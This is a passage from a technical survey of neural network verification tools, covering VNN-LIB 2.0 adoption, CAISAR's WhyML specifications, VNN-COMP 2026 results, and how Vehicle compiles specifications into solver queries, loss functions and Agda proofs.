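Adoption of VNN-LIB 2.0 has been quick. All 24 benchmarks in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 came in both versions 1.0 and 2.0, and four of the six in the extended track came only in 2.0. Entering a main-track benchmark is weak evidence that a tool supports version 2.0, because tools fell back on the 1.0 files when they could not read something. The extended track gives better evidence. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branching, had the best score on all six extended-track benchmarks.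 Vibecheck and PyRAT must each have entered at least one of the four 2.0-only benchmarks, because their total scores are too high for them to have skipped all four. CORA entered two of the four, both variants of ACAS Xu. SobolBox reads only version 1.0.

### CAISAR's language

CAISAR, from the French research institute CEA-List, lets people write specifications at a higher level than solver queries and generates the queries from them. Girard-Satabin, Alberti and colleagues (2022), who first described the platform in *CAISAR*, argue that no single verifier handles every problem efficiently, so users need one platform that gives them access to many verifiers.

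CAISAR extends Why3, an established system for proving ordinary programs correct, and uses its language, WhyML. WhyML is a typed first-order language, so its quantifiers range over data such as numbers and vectors. CAISAR adds operations for machine learning (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025, *The CAISAR Platform*). `read_model` loads a network from a file, `@@` applies it to a vector, and `read_dataset` loads labelled examples from a CSV file.

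One of their examples compares two networks, as an engineer might do after compressing one to save memory. In simplified notation:

```
let nn1 = read_model "first.onnx" in
let nn2 = read_model "second.onnx" in
forall x. has_length x 5 ->
  (forall i. 0 <= i < 5 -> 0 <= x[i] <= 1) ->
  -0.125 <= (nn1 @@ x)[0] - (nn2 @@ x)[0] <= 0.125
```

A specification can require that the first outputs of the two networks differ by at most 0.125 for all inputs between 0 and 1. The user states this property directly, and the tool negates it. Conditions can be named, so the same definition of robustness can be reused for any network, radius or dataset.

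### One specification, nine solvers

CAISAR first evaluates everything it can. It loads the two networks and replaces x with five unknown numbers, because `has_length` fixes the vector's length. The inner "forall" becomes ten ordinary bounds. A quantifier over a dataset likewise expands into one condition for each example.

The formula still contains two networks and a subtraction, which VNN-LIB 1.0 does not allow. CAISAR therefore moves part of the specification into the network. It builds a new graph that feeds the same five inputs to copies of both networks and subtracts one output from the other. VNN-LIB can express the remaining question of whether any permitted input makes the graph's output, d, smaller than −0.125 or larger than 0.125.

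The method also works when one network feeds another. Alberti and colleagues give the expression

nn₂(nn₁(x₁), x₁ + ε) + nn₁(x₀) > 0

Here nn₁ runs twice, and nn₂ takes one of the results as an input. CAISAR replaces the left side with a single network nn₃ with inputs x₀, x₁ and ε, leaving nn₃(x₀, x₁, ε) > 0.

Finally, CAISAR writes the query in each solver's format, runs the solvers and collects their answers. It supports six tools for machine learning, including α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, Marabou and nnenum, and three SMT solvers, Z3, CVC5 and Alt-Ergo. It also translates support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, into the same graph format.

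This translation can also deal with units. ACAS Xu property 1 covers intruders at least 55,947.691 feet away and limits the score for "clear of conflict" to at most 1,500. But the networks work with scaled numbers, and people usually write the solver queries in those numbers too. On the network's scale, the limit of 1,500 becomes (1,500 − 7.519) / 373.95, or about 3.991, which means nothing to an aviation engineer. The difference between the two forms of the property is called the embedding gap. In CAISAR, the user states the property in feet and writes the scaling as a function, which the tool builds into the graph.

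### What the translation costs

Alberti and colleagues tested ten ACAS Xu properties, each on one network, in both forms. The table shows how many definite answers each verifier gave.

| Verifier | Scaled numbers | Original units |
|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| maraboupy | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Marabou | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| PyRAT | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The properties are equivalent, so the translation caused the lost answers. CAISAR splits each vector into single numbers and adds a node for each, whereas verifiers work best on large tensors. PyRAT mostly ran out of time, and nnenum crashed on three properties because of a bug in how it reads ONNX files. Marabou failed on all ten because it lacks the operator that joins the numbers back together.

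The results from maraboupy, the Python interface to Marabou, are more worrying because all four of its answers in original units are counterexamples to properties that nnenum proved. For one of these properties, maraboupy also reported a counterexample in scaled numbers, although Marabou itself proved the property. Alberti and colleagues suspect a mismatch in precision, since CAISAR writes 64-bit numbers and the networks use 32-bit ones. Running the original network on the reported inputs would show whether the counterexamples are real. A user with only one verifier might not have noticed the conflict, so being able to send one specification to several tools is useful even when they are slow.

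CAISAR can state properties of several networks, but the verifiers have had little success proving them. In a test where one network feeds another, maraboupy rejected the property, and nnenum and PyRAT found no answer within an hour. In a test that compared two networks, every tool timed out. Alberti and colleagues published these results before VNN-LIB 2.0, which can express both properties without a merged graph. Verifiers that share bounds between networks may do better, but these tests can't show whether they do.

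CAISAR can only handle specifications in which it can work out every vector's length before it calls a solver. It does not directly support formulas that alternate quantifiers, such as "for every x there is a y". It also avoids translating conditionals into the network because few verifiers accept them.

Cordeiro and colleagues point out that WhyML has no dependent types, so a vector's type does not include its length. The user instead writes `has_length x 5` as a condition, and the type checker will not report an error if the network expects six inputs. Vehicle's specification language, by contrast, includes tensor sizes in types.

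CAISAR also provides no way to use the result in a larger proof. Why3 can work with interactive theorem provers, but none of CAISAR's nine solvers is one, and Alberti and colleagues do not describe a way to export the verified property. An engineer who proves property 1 in CAISAR and wants to prove that two aircraft never collide has to restate the property by hand in Agda or Rocq. Vehicle generates that statement for four provers, as *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* describes.

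The trusted base includes CAISAR's translation as well as the solver. Operations such as `read_model` and `@@` have no definition in WhyML, so their meaning depends on the code that interprets them. CAISAR also builds a new graph from the deployed network and parts of the specification, and the solver examines that graph.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

The main benefit of leaving the host language is scale. VNN-COMP measures it every year on rented computers of equal cost, most of which now have graphics processors. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that 8 teams took part that year. In 2026, there were 11 teams with 13 tools. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

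Its results on four benchmarks show how the outcome varies with the network and the property:

| Benchmark | Constants in the network | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image generators (cGAN) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Image classifiers (CORA) | 575,000 or 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |

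ACAS Xu gives the clearest comparison of solvers over time. Reluplex needed nearly eight hours for property 3 and timed out on property 7. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems, including property 7, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Faster hardware accounts for part of this improvement.

The CIFAR-100 results are the best measure of the advantage of using external provers. The larger of the two networks has 3.8 million constants, over 500 times as many as the example in StarChild's documentation, a Fashion MNIST model with about 7,000. The benchmark also excludes images that a simple bounding method could verify, so the remaining 200 problems are harder than average. Each problem had a time limit of 100 seconds.

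The largest network in the competition is VGGNet-16, with 138 million parameters. The 18 problems on it allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to every pixel. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points, and α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 out of 2,400, so it must have solved at least one VGGNet-16 problem. But a counterexample earns as many points as a proof and is often much easier to find.

These figures apply to particular kinds of property and network. The image properties mostly concern small changes to a single picture. Verification is also easier for networks trained with it in mind, though this training usually lowers accuracy. One benchmark uses classifiers trained in this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range, one network labels 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN can certify 66.0%. With changes of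 up to 8/255, the figures for another network are 57.2% and 35.5%. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, are harder to verify, so the benchmark devoted to them uses two small image classifiers, with at most three layers and 76,000 constants.

The 2026 results include some wrong answers. Ladner and colleagues list 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. They list none for Vibecheck, which came second overall, although its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

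A clean record is limited evidence of soundness, because the judges reject a disputed "unsat" answer only if another tool supplies a valid counterexample. If no tool finds one, a false proof can go unnoticed. Two benchmarks reduce this risk. One encodes 3-SAT problems with known answers as networks, and the other hides counterexamples where standard searches are likely to miss them. In the longer term, the organisers aim to require a checkable proof with every "unsat" answer.

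## Vehicle: compiling one specification into solver queries

Vehicle, like CAISAR, generates solver queries from a readable specification. Its language has dependent types, and its compiler can also turn the specification into code for a theorem prover or a loss function for training. *The Vehicle Tutorial* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2023) argues that people should have to write a specification only once, in terms of the problem rather than the network's input vector, and independently of any particular training or verification tool.

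### A language for specifications

Daggitt and colleagues demonstrate Vehicle on a car that drives along a straight road in a cross-wind. A sensor measures the car's distance from the centre of the road, with an error of up to 0.25 metres. The road is 6 metres wide, so the readings stay between −3.25 and 3.25 while the car is on it. At each step, a network takes the current reading x₀ and the previous reading x₁, and returns N, a change in the car's sideways velocity. Whenever both readings are in that range, the network must satisfy

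−1.25 < N + 2x₀ − x₁ < 1.25

a condition from which Daggitt and colleagues prove that the car never leaves the road. In slightly simplified notation, the specification is:

```
type Input  = Tensor Real [2]
type Output = Tensor Real [1]

@network
controller : Input -> Output

normalise : Input -> Input
normalise x = [ (x ! 0 + 4) / 8 , (x ! 1 + 4) / 8 ]

safeInput : Input -> Bool
safeInput x = -3.25 <= x ! 0 <= 3.25 and -3.25 <= x ! 1 <= 3.25

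safeOutput : Input -> Bool
safeOutput x =
  -1.25 < controller (normalise x) ! 0 + 2 * (x ! 0) - x ! 1 < 1.25

@property
safe : Bool
safe = forall x . safeInput x => safeOutput x
```

The operator `!` picks out one entry of a tensor, counting from 0. The function `normalise` converts readings in metres to the scale the network uses, where −4 becomes 0 and 4 becomes 1.

The `@network` line declares only the controller's type. The user supplies the ONNX file when running the compiler, so the same specification works for a retrained network. Similar declarations, `@parameter` and `@dataset`, introduce values that the author doesn't yet know or that are too large to write out. The `@property` line marks the statement to verify.

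Vehicle's types include vector sizes. The type checker therefore rejects `x ! 2`, since x has only indices 0 and 1, and it also rejects a network that expects three inputs. The required behaviour is written in `safe` as an ordinary Boolean expression, which passes the type checker whether it is true or false. F* and Liquid Haskell can put such a condition into the network's type, but Vehicle always leaves it for a solver to check.

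The language is functional, so definitions can take other functions as arguments and authors can build long specifications from short ones. For example, the tutorial's version of ACAS Xu property 3 combines separately named conditions for a valid input, an intruder directly ahead and an intruder moving towards the aircraft. The language has no recursion because it is meant for stating properties, not for running general programs.

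### The embedding gap

A program rarely passes its data to a network unchanged. Let P be the set of meaningful inputs, such as distances in metres, and R the set of meaningful results. The program uses three functions in turn:

- an embedding e : P → ℝᵐ, which turns a meaningful input into a vector
- the network f : ℝᵐ → ℝⁿ
- an unembedding u : ℝⁿ → R, which turns the network's output into a meaningful result

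The program as a whole uses u ∘ f ∘ e, which applies e first and u last. For the car, e is `normalise` and u returns its input unchanged, because the network outputs the change in velocity directly.

A domain expert can state a property Φ of u ∘ f ∘ e in metres, but a network verifier can only check a property Ξ of f alone. The proof therefore needs a link between them:

for every network g, Ξ(g) implies Φ(u ∘ g ∘ e)

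Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to establish this link. Network verifiers can't establish it because e and u may involve discrete data or arbitrary computation. A theorem prover can reason about both functions, but its user would have to write out Ξ by hand, possibly for tens of thousands of inputs. According to Daggitt and colleagues, people usually write the property separately for the training tool, the verifier and the theorem prover, and judge informally that the three versions agree.

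The two forms can look unrelated. *Efficient compilation of expressive problem space specifications to neural network solvers* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) gives the example of a rule that a car more than 100 metres from an object should brake with a force below 250 newtons. After scaling, the same rule might compare a distance with 0.7514 and a force with 0.1123, and no one can tell from those numbers whether the rule is sensible.

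### From metres to two queries

Vehicle derives Ξ from Φ by solving equations. For the car, it looks for a counterexample, meaning readings that satisfy `safeInput` and violate `safeOutput`. It replaces the call to the controller with fresh variables, z₀ and z₁ for the network's inputs and N for its output, and records how the inputs relate to the readings:

z₀ = (x₀ + 4) / 8 and z₁ = (x₁ + 4) / 8

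A solver query may mention only the network's own inputs and outputs, so the compiler has to eliminate x₀ and x₁. It rearranges the equations to get x₀ = 8z₀ − 4 and x₁ = 8z₁ − 4, and substitutes these everywhere. The condition −3.25 ≤ 8z₀ − 4 ≤ 3.25 becomes

0.09375 ≤ z₀ ≤ 0.90625

and z₁ has the same bounds. The expression in the output condition becomes

N + 2(8z₀ − 4) − (8z₁ − 4) = N + 16z₀ − 8z₁ − 4

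This must lie between −1.25 and 1.25, so N + 16z₀ − 8z₁ must lie between 2.75 and 5.25. A counterexample can violate either limit, and each gives a query:

| | Bounds on the inputs | Condition to satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 0.09375 ≤ z₀, z₁ ≤ 0.90625 | N + 16z₀ − 8z₁ ≤ 2.75 |
| Query 2 | 0.09375 ≤ z₀, z₁ ≤ 0.90625 | N + 16z₀ − 8z₁ ≥ 5.25 |

The car's network has the required property exactly when the solver, Marabou, returns "unsat" for both queries. If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back to the original units. Suppose the controller always returns N = 0. The inputs z₀ = 0.90625 and z₁ = 0.09375 then satisfy the second query, since 14.5 − 0.75 = 13.75. Vehicle would report them as a current reading of 3.25 metres and a previous reading of −3.25 metres.

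Without the compiler, a user would have to do this algebra by hand. The effects of some plausible mistakes are easiest to see with an ideal controller, N = x₁ − 2x₀, which makes the original expression exactly 0.

| Slip | Effect |
|---|---|
| Leaving the input bounds at −3.25 and 3.25 | The search covers readings from −30 to 22 metres |
| Scaling the bounds but testing N + 2z₀ − z₁ | The ideal controller fails |
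| Forgetting the −4, and comparing N + 16z₀ − 8z₁ with −1.25 and 1.25 | The ideal controller fails on every input, and one whose output is 4 too low passes |
| Putting both output conditions into one query, joined by "and" | Every controller passes, because no number is both at most 2.75 and at least 5.25 |

Strange counterexamples would probably expose the first two mistakes. The last is more dangerous because the solver would return "unsat" for any network.

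Vehicle removes these risks but can't check whether the specification describes the right scaling. The car specification in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* applies the controller directly to the readings, without `normalise`. This is correct only if the network was trained on metres rather than scaled values. The type checker accepts the specification with or without `normalise`, because `x` and `normalise x` have the same type.

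CAISAR instead handles units by adding the scaling to the network's graph, after which several verifiers could no longer answer some ACAS Xu queries. Vehicle puts the scaling into the query and leaves the ONNX file unchanged, so the solver examines the network that the program will use. Some verifiers can still have trouble with Vehicle's queries, because each car query has an inequality that mixes inputs and outputs. The network in VNN-COMP's aircraft-taxiing benchmark had to be modified to handle this kind of condition. Marabou accepts such inequalities.

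CAISAR users can already state properties in feet, so Daggitt and colleagues' claim that CAISAR does not solve the embedding gap is too strong. However, CAISAR does not use the specification for training.

### When the equations are less convenient

The car is an easy case because each reading has its own equation. In other specifications there are fewer equations than variables. Suppose that a property concerns f(a + b), where a and b both lie between 0 and 1. The compiler has one equation, X = a + b, for two unknowns. It can replace a with X − b, but b then appears only in inequalities:

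0 ≤ b ≤ 1 and X − 1 ≤ b ≤ X

Daggitt and colleagues handle this with Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which removes a variable by requiring each of its lower bounds to be at most each of its upper bounds. Here the lower bounds on b are 0 and X − 1, and the upper bounds are 1 and X. The four comparisons reduce to 0 ≤ X ≤ 2.

If-then-else expressions need a different step, because they can hide a choice inside an arithmetic expression. The compiler moves the choice outwards, so that

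0 ≤ (if c then p else q)

becomes "c holds and 0 ≤ p, or c fails and 0 ≤ q". A property can also apply a network to its own output or to that of another network. The compiler then introduces new input and output variables for each application and records an equation linking them.

The solver has to analyse a separate copy of the network for each application, so unnecessary copies add computation. A condition such as "f(a) > 0 and f(a) < 1" mentions f twice but needs only one copy. Duplicates are harder to spot when the specification contains f(u) and f(v) and a condition elsewhere says that u equals v. Vehicle therefore looks for duplicates after eliminating the user's variables, by grouping the applications whose inputs the equations force to be equal.

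### What solvers refuse

Vehicle does not increase the range of properties that a solver can handle. Marabou looks for a single assignment of values that satisfies a set of linear constraints, so it cannot handle properties with nonlinear constraints or alternating quantifiers ("for every x there exists a y"), though both are easy to write in Vehicle's language.

A constraint is non-linear if it multiplies two unknowns or raises one to a power. The compiler accepts the scaling (x + 4)/8 because it only adds and divides by constants. Daggitt and colleagues give the non-linear example "f(a³) ≥ 0 for every a", which leads to the equation X = a³, where X is the input to f. The compiler has no method for such equations, so it rejects the specification. Every real number is the cube of some real number, so the specification is equivalent to "f(x) ≥ 0 for every x", which would compile.

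The other kind has alternating quantifiers, as in "for every y there is an x with f(x) = y". A counterexample would be a y that f never outputs. To confirm it, the solver would have to check every x, which a single satisfying assignment cannot express.

Authors can write such specifications by accident, especially when they reuse definitions. Daggitt, Atkey and colleagues (2023), in *Compiling Higher-Order Specifications to SMT Solvers*, illustrate this with a function that tests whether f ever produces the value y:

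```
inRange : Real -> Bool
inRange y = exists x . f x == y

zeroAndOneInRange : Bool
zeroAndOneInRange = inRange 0 and inRange 1

surjective : Bool
surjective = forall y . inRange y
```

Vehicle can compile `zeroAndOneInRange` but not `surjective`, although both use `inRange` and neither definition itself contains two different quantifiers. In a specification of several hundred lines, `inRange` might be defined far from the line that makes compilation fail.

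### Tracing the quantifiers and the multiplications

To find the cause, Vehicle runs its type checker again with more detailed types. Every Boolean type now carries a class that records which quantifiers the expression contains. "Parallel" means that it contains both kinds, but neither lies inside the other. The checker works outwards from the smallest expressions, using these rules:

| Class of the expression | After `exists` | After `forall` | After `not` |
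|---|---|---|---|
| No quantifiers | existential | universal | no quantifiers |
| Existential | existential | alternating | universal |
| Universal | alternating | universal | existential |
| Parallel | alternating | alternating | parallel |
| Alternating | alternating | alternating | alternating |

When "and" joins an existential expression to a universal one, the result is parallel. Joining two expressions of the same class leaves the class unchanged.

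The two specifications start in the same way. The comparison `f x == y` has no quantifiers, so `exists x . f x == y` is existential, and so is any call to `inRange`. From there they differ:

| Expression | Class | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `inRange 0 and inRange 1` | existential | accepted |
| `forall y . inRange y` | alternating | rejected |

Vehicle turns the accepted specification into a query for a and b such that f(a) = 0 and f(b) = 1. A "sat" result means that this property holds, but for a universal property such as the car's, it means that there is a counterexample. Vehicle splits a parallel property into separate queries of the two kinds.

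Vehicle prints an explanation of the rejection. The explanation gives the positions of the inner `exists` and the outer `forall` it alternates with, and states that the `exists` comes from the call to `inRange`. The checker can do this because each class includes a record of how it arose.

The compiler can't reliably detect alternating quantifiers by searching the text for `forall` and `exists`. The specification `forall y . not forall x . f x != y` contains only `forall`, but the `not` turns the inner quantifier into an existential one, so the quantifiers alternate. "For every x there is an index i, from 0 to 4, for which some condition holds" contains both quantifiers but causes no problem, because the compiler can write out the five cases and join them with "or".

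A similar pass detects non-linear terms. It classifies each real-valued expression, in increasing order, as constant, linear or non-linear in the quantified variables. A sum takes the higher class of its two parts. A constant times a linear expression is linear, and the product of two linear expressions is non-linear. With `square y = y * y`, `square 3` is constant, but Vehicle rejects `forall x . f x > square x` because it multiplies `x` by itself. The error message locates the multiplication and traces both factors back through `square` to the quantifier that introduced `x`.

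The class of `square` depends on its argument, so the checker gives it a general type that relates the class of the result to that of the input, then works out the class separately at each call. Specification writers never see these types and don't have to annotate anything.

Other tools provide less help with the same mistakes. In tests by Daggitt and colleagues, Z3 reported that its linear logic does not support non-linear arithmetic, but did not locate the multiplication that caused the error. A 2021 version of F* failed to prove the true statement that "for every y there is an x with x + 1 = y". Its error message cited "incomplete quantifiers" and suggested raising limits, which would not have helped. F* can handle some alternating quantifiers if the programmer supplies hints, so the comparison is about the quality of error messages, not what each tool can prove.

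The type-based check is sometimes too strict. In `[x * x, 0] ! 1`, the index selects the 0, so the product doesn't affect the result, but the check still classifies the expression as non-linear. Daggitt and colleagues suggest either accepting this or running the check only after compilation has failed. The second option never rejects a usable specification, but the explanation it prints may be wrong.

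An alternative is to simplify the whole specification first, as Z3 does, and record the history of every expression. That would accept everything the solver can handle. Daggitt and colleagues expect it to need too much memory for large specifications, because the record grows with the number of simplification steps. They also point out that, unlike a type checker, this approach can't check a library in isolation.

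### The cost of large tensors

The car has two inputs, so solving for each one separately takes no noticeable time. An image may have thousands. Suppose that a specification applies a network to a + c, where a is an unknown tensor with n entries and c is a constant image. Written out entry by entry, this gives n equations of the same form:

a₁ + c₁ = X₁, …, aₙ + cₙ = Xₙ

The compiler would have to solve each of these and substitute the answer throughout a query whose length also grows with n. In Daggitt and colleagues' analysis, the worst-case number of steps is at least the number of entries in the tensor multiplied by the number of parts (rows and single entries) it can be split into. A 28-by-28 image has 784 entries and 812 such parts, so the worst case is at least about 640,000 steps. For a vector with 6,000 entries, it is at least 36 million.

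Vehicle avoids most of this work by treating the tensor as a single unknown for as long as possible. It solves a + c = X once, gets a = X − c, and makes one substitution. If a later condition refers to one entry of a, the compiler takes the same entry of X and c, so a[5] becomes X[5] − c[5]. It tries each row, and then each entry, only if it can't find an equation for the whole tensor.

This method must distinguish operations that can act on whole tensors, such as addition, from those that need separate entries. The compiler has to split a tensor into its entries when a specification builds its input entry by entry, as the simplified `normalise` does. If no equation determines a single entry, the published algorithm stops with an error, unless its equation solver can eliminate the variable another way.

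Daggitt and colleagues revised the paper in 2026 under the title *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*. They measured compilation time on a laptop processor, averaging over ten runs and excluding type checking.

| Specification | Size of the input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All ten ACAS Xu properties | 5 entries | 42 queries in 0.47 seconds |
| Robustness | 100 to 6,000 entries | time grows in proportion to the size |
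| Monotonicity, with two applications of the network | 100 to 6,000 entries | time grows in proportion to the size |

No compiler can do fundamentally better on the last two, because the number of conditions in the queries is proportional to the input size. Daggitt and colleagues also ran the robustness test with the optimisation turned off, so that the compiler always worked entry by entry. Compilation soon became impractical, even for fairly small networks. This is good evidence that the improvement comes from keeping tensors whole.

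The tested range includes the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-100 image but ends far below the 150,528 inputs of VGGNet-16. The specifications also had few alternatives joined by "or". Most solvers accept only conditions joined by "and", so each combination of alternatives needs its own query. Ten independent two-way choices would produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 queries. Daggitt and colleagues leave this growth out of their analysis because solving so many queries would take far longer than generating them.

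*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* gives compilation time as one reason for keeping Vehicle outside theorem provers. Inside a theorem prover, just generating the queries for a large input tensor may be too slow.

### Whether the query means what the specification means

A mistake in the compiler could have the same effect as a mistake in translating by hand, so it is valuable to prove that the compiler preserves the specification's meaning. Daggitt and colleagues wrote a version of the translation in Agda and proved that, for any function f, an existential specification that passes the linearity check is true exactly when the generated formula is satisfiable. *Vehicle* later reports Agda proofs for the solver queries and the loss functions.

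These proofs cover a mathematical model of the language, not the Haskell compiler that people run. The tensor-based algorithm has only an informal argument for its correctness. Nearly all its steps rewrite one part of the specification at a time, so each can be checked separately. The exception is the step that collects equations from network applications and adds them elsewhere in the formula. Daggitt and colleagues argue that this is safe because each equation restricts only a variable that the compiler has just created. They leave a formal proof to future work, so the compiler remains part of the trusted base.

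### A loss function from the same specification

Networks often fail to learn a required property from data alone. If a network fails verification, Vehicle can turn the same specification into a loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce. According to Vehicle's *Introduction*, the compiler generates these functions for PyTorch and TensorFlow, and users can also use them to search for counterexamples.

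Training works by calculating how a small change to each weight would affect the loss. A true-or-false answer is useless for this, because it usually stays the same when a weight changes slightly. Let t stand for N + 2x₀ − x₁ in the car specification. The property is false at both t = 2 and t = 10, but the answer "false" doesn't indicate that t = 2 is closer to being acceptable or that N should decrease.

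A differentiable logic replaces "false" with a number that measures how badly the condition fails. Vehicle supports five such logics. In DL2, zero means true, the condition a ≤ b becomes max(0, a − b), "and" becomes addition and "or" becomes multiplication. If one ignores the small adjustment for strict inequalities, the car's output condition becomes

loss = max(0, −1.25 − t) + max(0, t − 1.25)

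The loss is 0 at t = 0, 0.75 at t = 2 and 8.75 at t = 10. Above t = 1.25 it rises at the same rate as N, so training adjusts the weights to lower N. The formula has a slope everywhere except at the two corners, t = −1.25 and t = 1.25.

Training can't evaluate the loss for every possible pair of readings the quantifier covers, so Vehicle splits the specification, again with an extra pass of the type checker. The condition `safeInput` determines the region from which to sample readings, and `safeOutput` supplies the loss at each sample. Training and verification both use the scaling in `normalise`, so any change to it applies to both.

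With a suitable logic, any specification that passes the ordinary type checker has a loss function, including ones such as `surjective` that the solver backend rejects. A loss of zero on the sampled readings does not prove the property for the readings between them, so Marabou still has to check the retrained network.

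## Vehicle: bringing the solver's answer back into a theorem prover

When Marabou returns "unsat" for both of the car's queries, it proves that the network satisfies an inequality relating two sensor readings to a change in velocity. The inequality does not include the road or the wind. To prove that the car never leaves the road, someone also has to model how the car moves and reason about every future step. Vehicle's language is not designed for this, so Vehicle exports the verified property to a theorem prover.

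### Splitting the proof

*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* writes the whole system as W(S(N)). N is the network, S is the ordinary software that calls it, and W is the physical world around them. Let Φ be the safety property of the whole system, such as "the car never leaves the road". The proof uses a second property, ψ, which concerns only the network, and has two parts:

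- ψ(N)
- for every function f, ψ(f) implies Φ(W(S(f)))

A solver proves the first part, and a person proves the second in a theorem prover. Substituting N for f then gives Φ(W(S(N))). The second part holds for every function, so its proof doesn't contain the network's weights. After retraining, only the solver has to run again.

Fully automatic tools such as CORA and JuliaReach take the network and the physical model together and compute which states the system can reach, so nobody has to find ψ. But their guarantees usually cover a limited number of steps, rarely more than a few hundred according to Daggitt and colleagues, and their performance drops quickly as the system grows or the period gets longer. A proof by induction covers any number of steps, but a person must find a ψ that is strong enough to imply safety and simple enough for a solver. If a network violates ψ, it may still be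 safe in practice, but the method proves nothing about it.

Samuel Teuber and others had already split a safety proof in this way. They proved ψ(N) with the solver NCubeV and the second part in KeYmaera X, a prover for systems that combine software with continuous motion. They joined the two results on paper, so no tool checked that the property proved in NCubeV was the one assumed in KeYmaera X. Vehicle generates both versions from one specification, which removes that source of error. Teuber later wrote Vehicle's export to Isabelle.

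The earlier work still has one advantage, because NCubeV accepts polynomial constraints while Marabou needs linear ones. Daggitt and colleagues did not repeat some standard benchmarks because these need non-linear properties of the network, and the solvers that can handle such properties do not yet read VNN-LIB 2.0.

### Why the car stays on the road

Daggitt and colleagues modelled the car in Agda in 2022, adapting a problem that Boyer, Green and Moore had published in 1990 with a conventional controller. The state consists of the wind speed w, the car's distance p from the centre of the road, its sideways velocity v and the latest sensor reading s. All four start at 0. At each step the wind speed shifts by at most 1, and the sensor has an error e of at most 0.25. With a prime marking the new values, the model computes:

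w′ = w + wind shift
p′ = p + v + w′
s′ = p′ + e′
v′ = v + N(s′, s)

The car is on the road as long as p is between −3 and 3. The property ψ, which Marabou checked, is that δ = N(s′, s) + 2s′ − s is between −1.25 and 1.25 whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25.

To see why this is enough, take the position one step later:

next position = p′ + v′ + w′ + next wind shift

Replacing v′ with v + N(s′, s) leaves the sum v + w′, which equals p′ − p by the second line of the model. This gives

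next position = 2p′ − p + N(s′, s) + next wind shift

Each position is a reading minus its error, so p′ = s′ − e′ and p = s − e. Substituting these gives

next position = e − 2e′ + δ + next wind shift

The absolute value of the right-hand side is below 0.25 + 0.5 + 1.25 + 1 = 3, so the car is still on the road. The next reading differs from the next position by at most 0.25 and is therefore within 3.25, so ψ applies again at the following step. At the first step, the position equals the first wind shift, which is at most 1, and the reading is at most 1.25. By induction, the car stays on the road for every possible sequence of wind shifts and sensor errors, however long.

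The calculation also explains the limit of 1.25 in the specification. Sensor errors and one wind shift can move the car by up to 1.75 metres, which leaves 1.25 of the 3 metres.

The wind speed and the velocity have both cancelled out, so they may grow without limit. Suppose that the wind speed rises by 1 at every step, the sensor makes no errors, and the controller is the ideal one, for which δ is always 0:

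| Step | Wind speed | Position | New velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | −4 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | −101 |

The car stays 1 metre from the centre while its steering cancels an ever stronger wind, which no real car could do. The model also checks the position only once per step, and Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that continuous equations would describe the motion better. The theorem is therefore a good test of how to join the two halves of a proof, but not evidence that a real car would be safe.

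The network in the 2022 version had three layers and over 20,000 nodes. Marabou proved both queries in about 20 seconds on a mid-range laptop. Daggitt and colleagues described the network as three orders of magnitude larger than the networks of 10 or 20 nodes in Coq proofs, but admitted that it was far larger than such an easy problem requires. The Agda proof would be the same for a network with 20 nodes, so the size of the network no longer limits the theorem prover. It remains open how large a network Marabou can handle on a harder property.

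### What each prover receives

A user first runs `vehicle verify`, which calls Marabou and stores the result in a cache, and then `vehicle export`, which writes a file for the theorem prover. Vehicle's *Exporting to Agda* prints the file for the car. Its main declarations, slightly simplified, are:

```
postulate
  controller : Input → Tensor ℚ [1]

abstract
  safe : ∀ x → SafeInput x → SafeOutput x
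  safe = checkSpecification (location of the cache)
```

The postulate makes `controller` an opaque function. `SafeInput` and `SafeOutput` are Agda definitions of the two conditions, with 3.25 written as 13/4. The last two lines give `safe` its type, the property ψ, and its proof, which is only a call to the macro `checkSpecification`. Agda runs this macro during type checking, and the macro uses Vehicle to check whether the cache records a successful verification. The generated file must enable an Agda option that allows running external programs.

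The cache also contains a hash of the ONNX file's contents. If someone retrains the network and overwrites the file, the hash no longer matches and the check fails. The macro never calls Marabou itself, because Agda users recheck their files constantly while they work, and waiting 20 seconds or more each time would make the prover unpleasant to use.

This check has gaps. Vehicle's *Exporting a specification to an ITP* (interactive theorem prover) explains that Agda runs the macro only when it first checks the file or when the file's text changes, so a user who retrains the network during a session may keep working with an outdated result. In 2022, Daggitt and colleagues noted that someone could also edit the statement of `safe`, for example by changing 1.25 to 0.25, and the macro would still accept it. Vehicle had a hash of the generated Agda file but could not check the current file against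 it, because an Agda macro could not find out which file it was running in.

Agda's standard library has no standard definition of real numbers, so the export uses rational numbers (ℚ). This is sound for ReLU networks with rational weights, because they turn rational inputs into rational outputs, but it would not be sound for a network with sigmoids.

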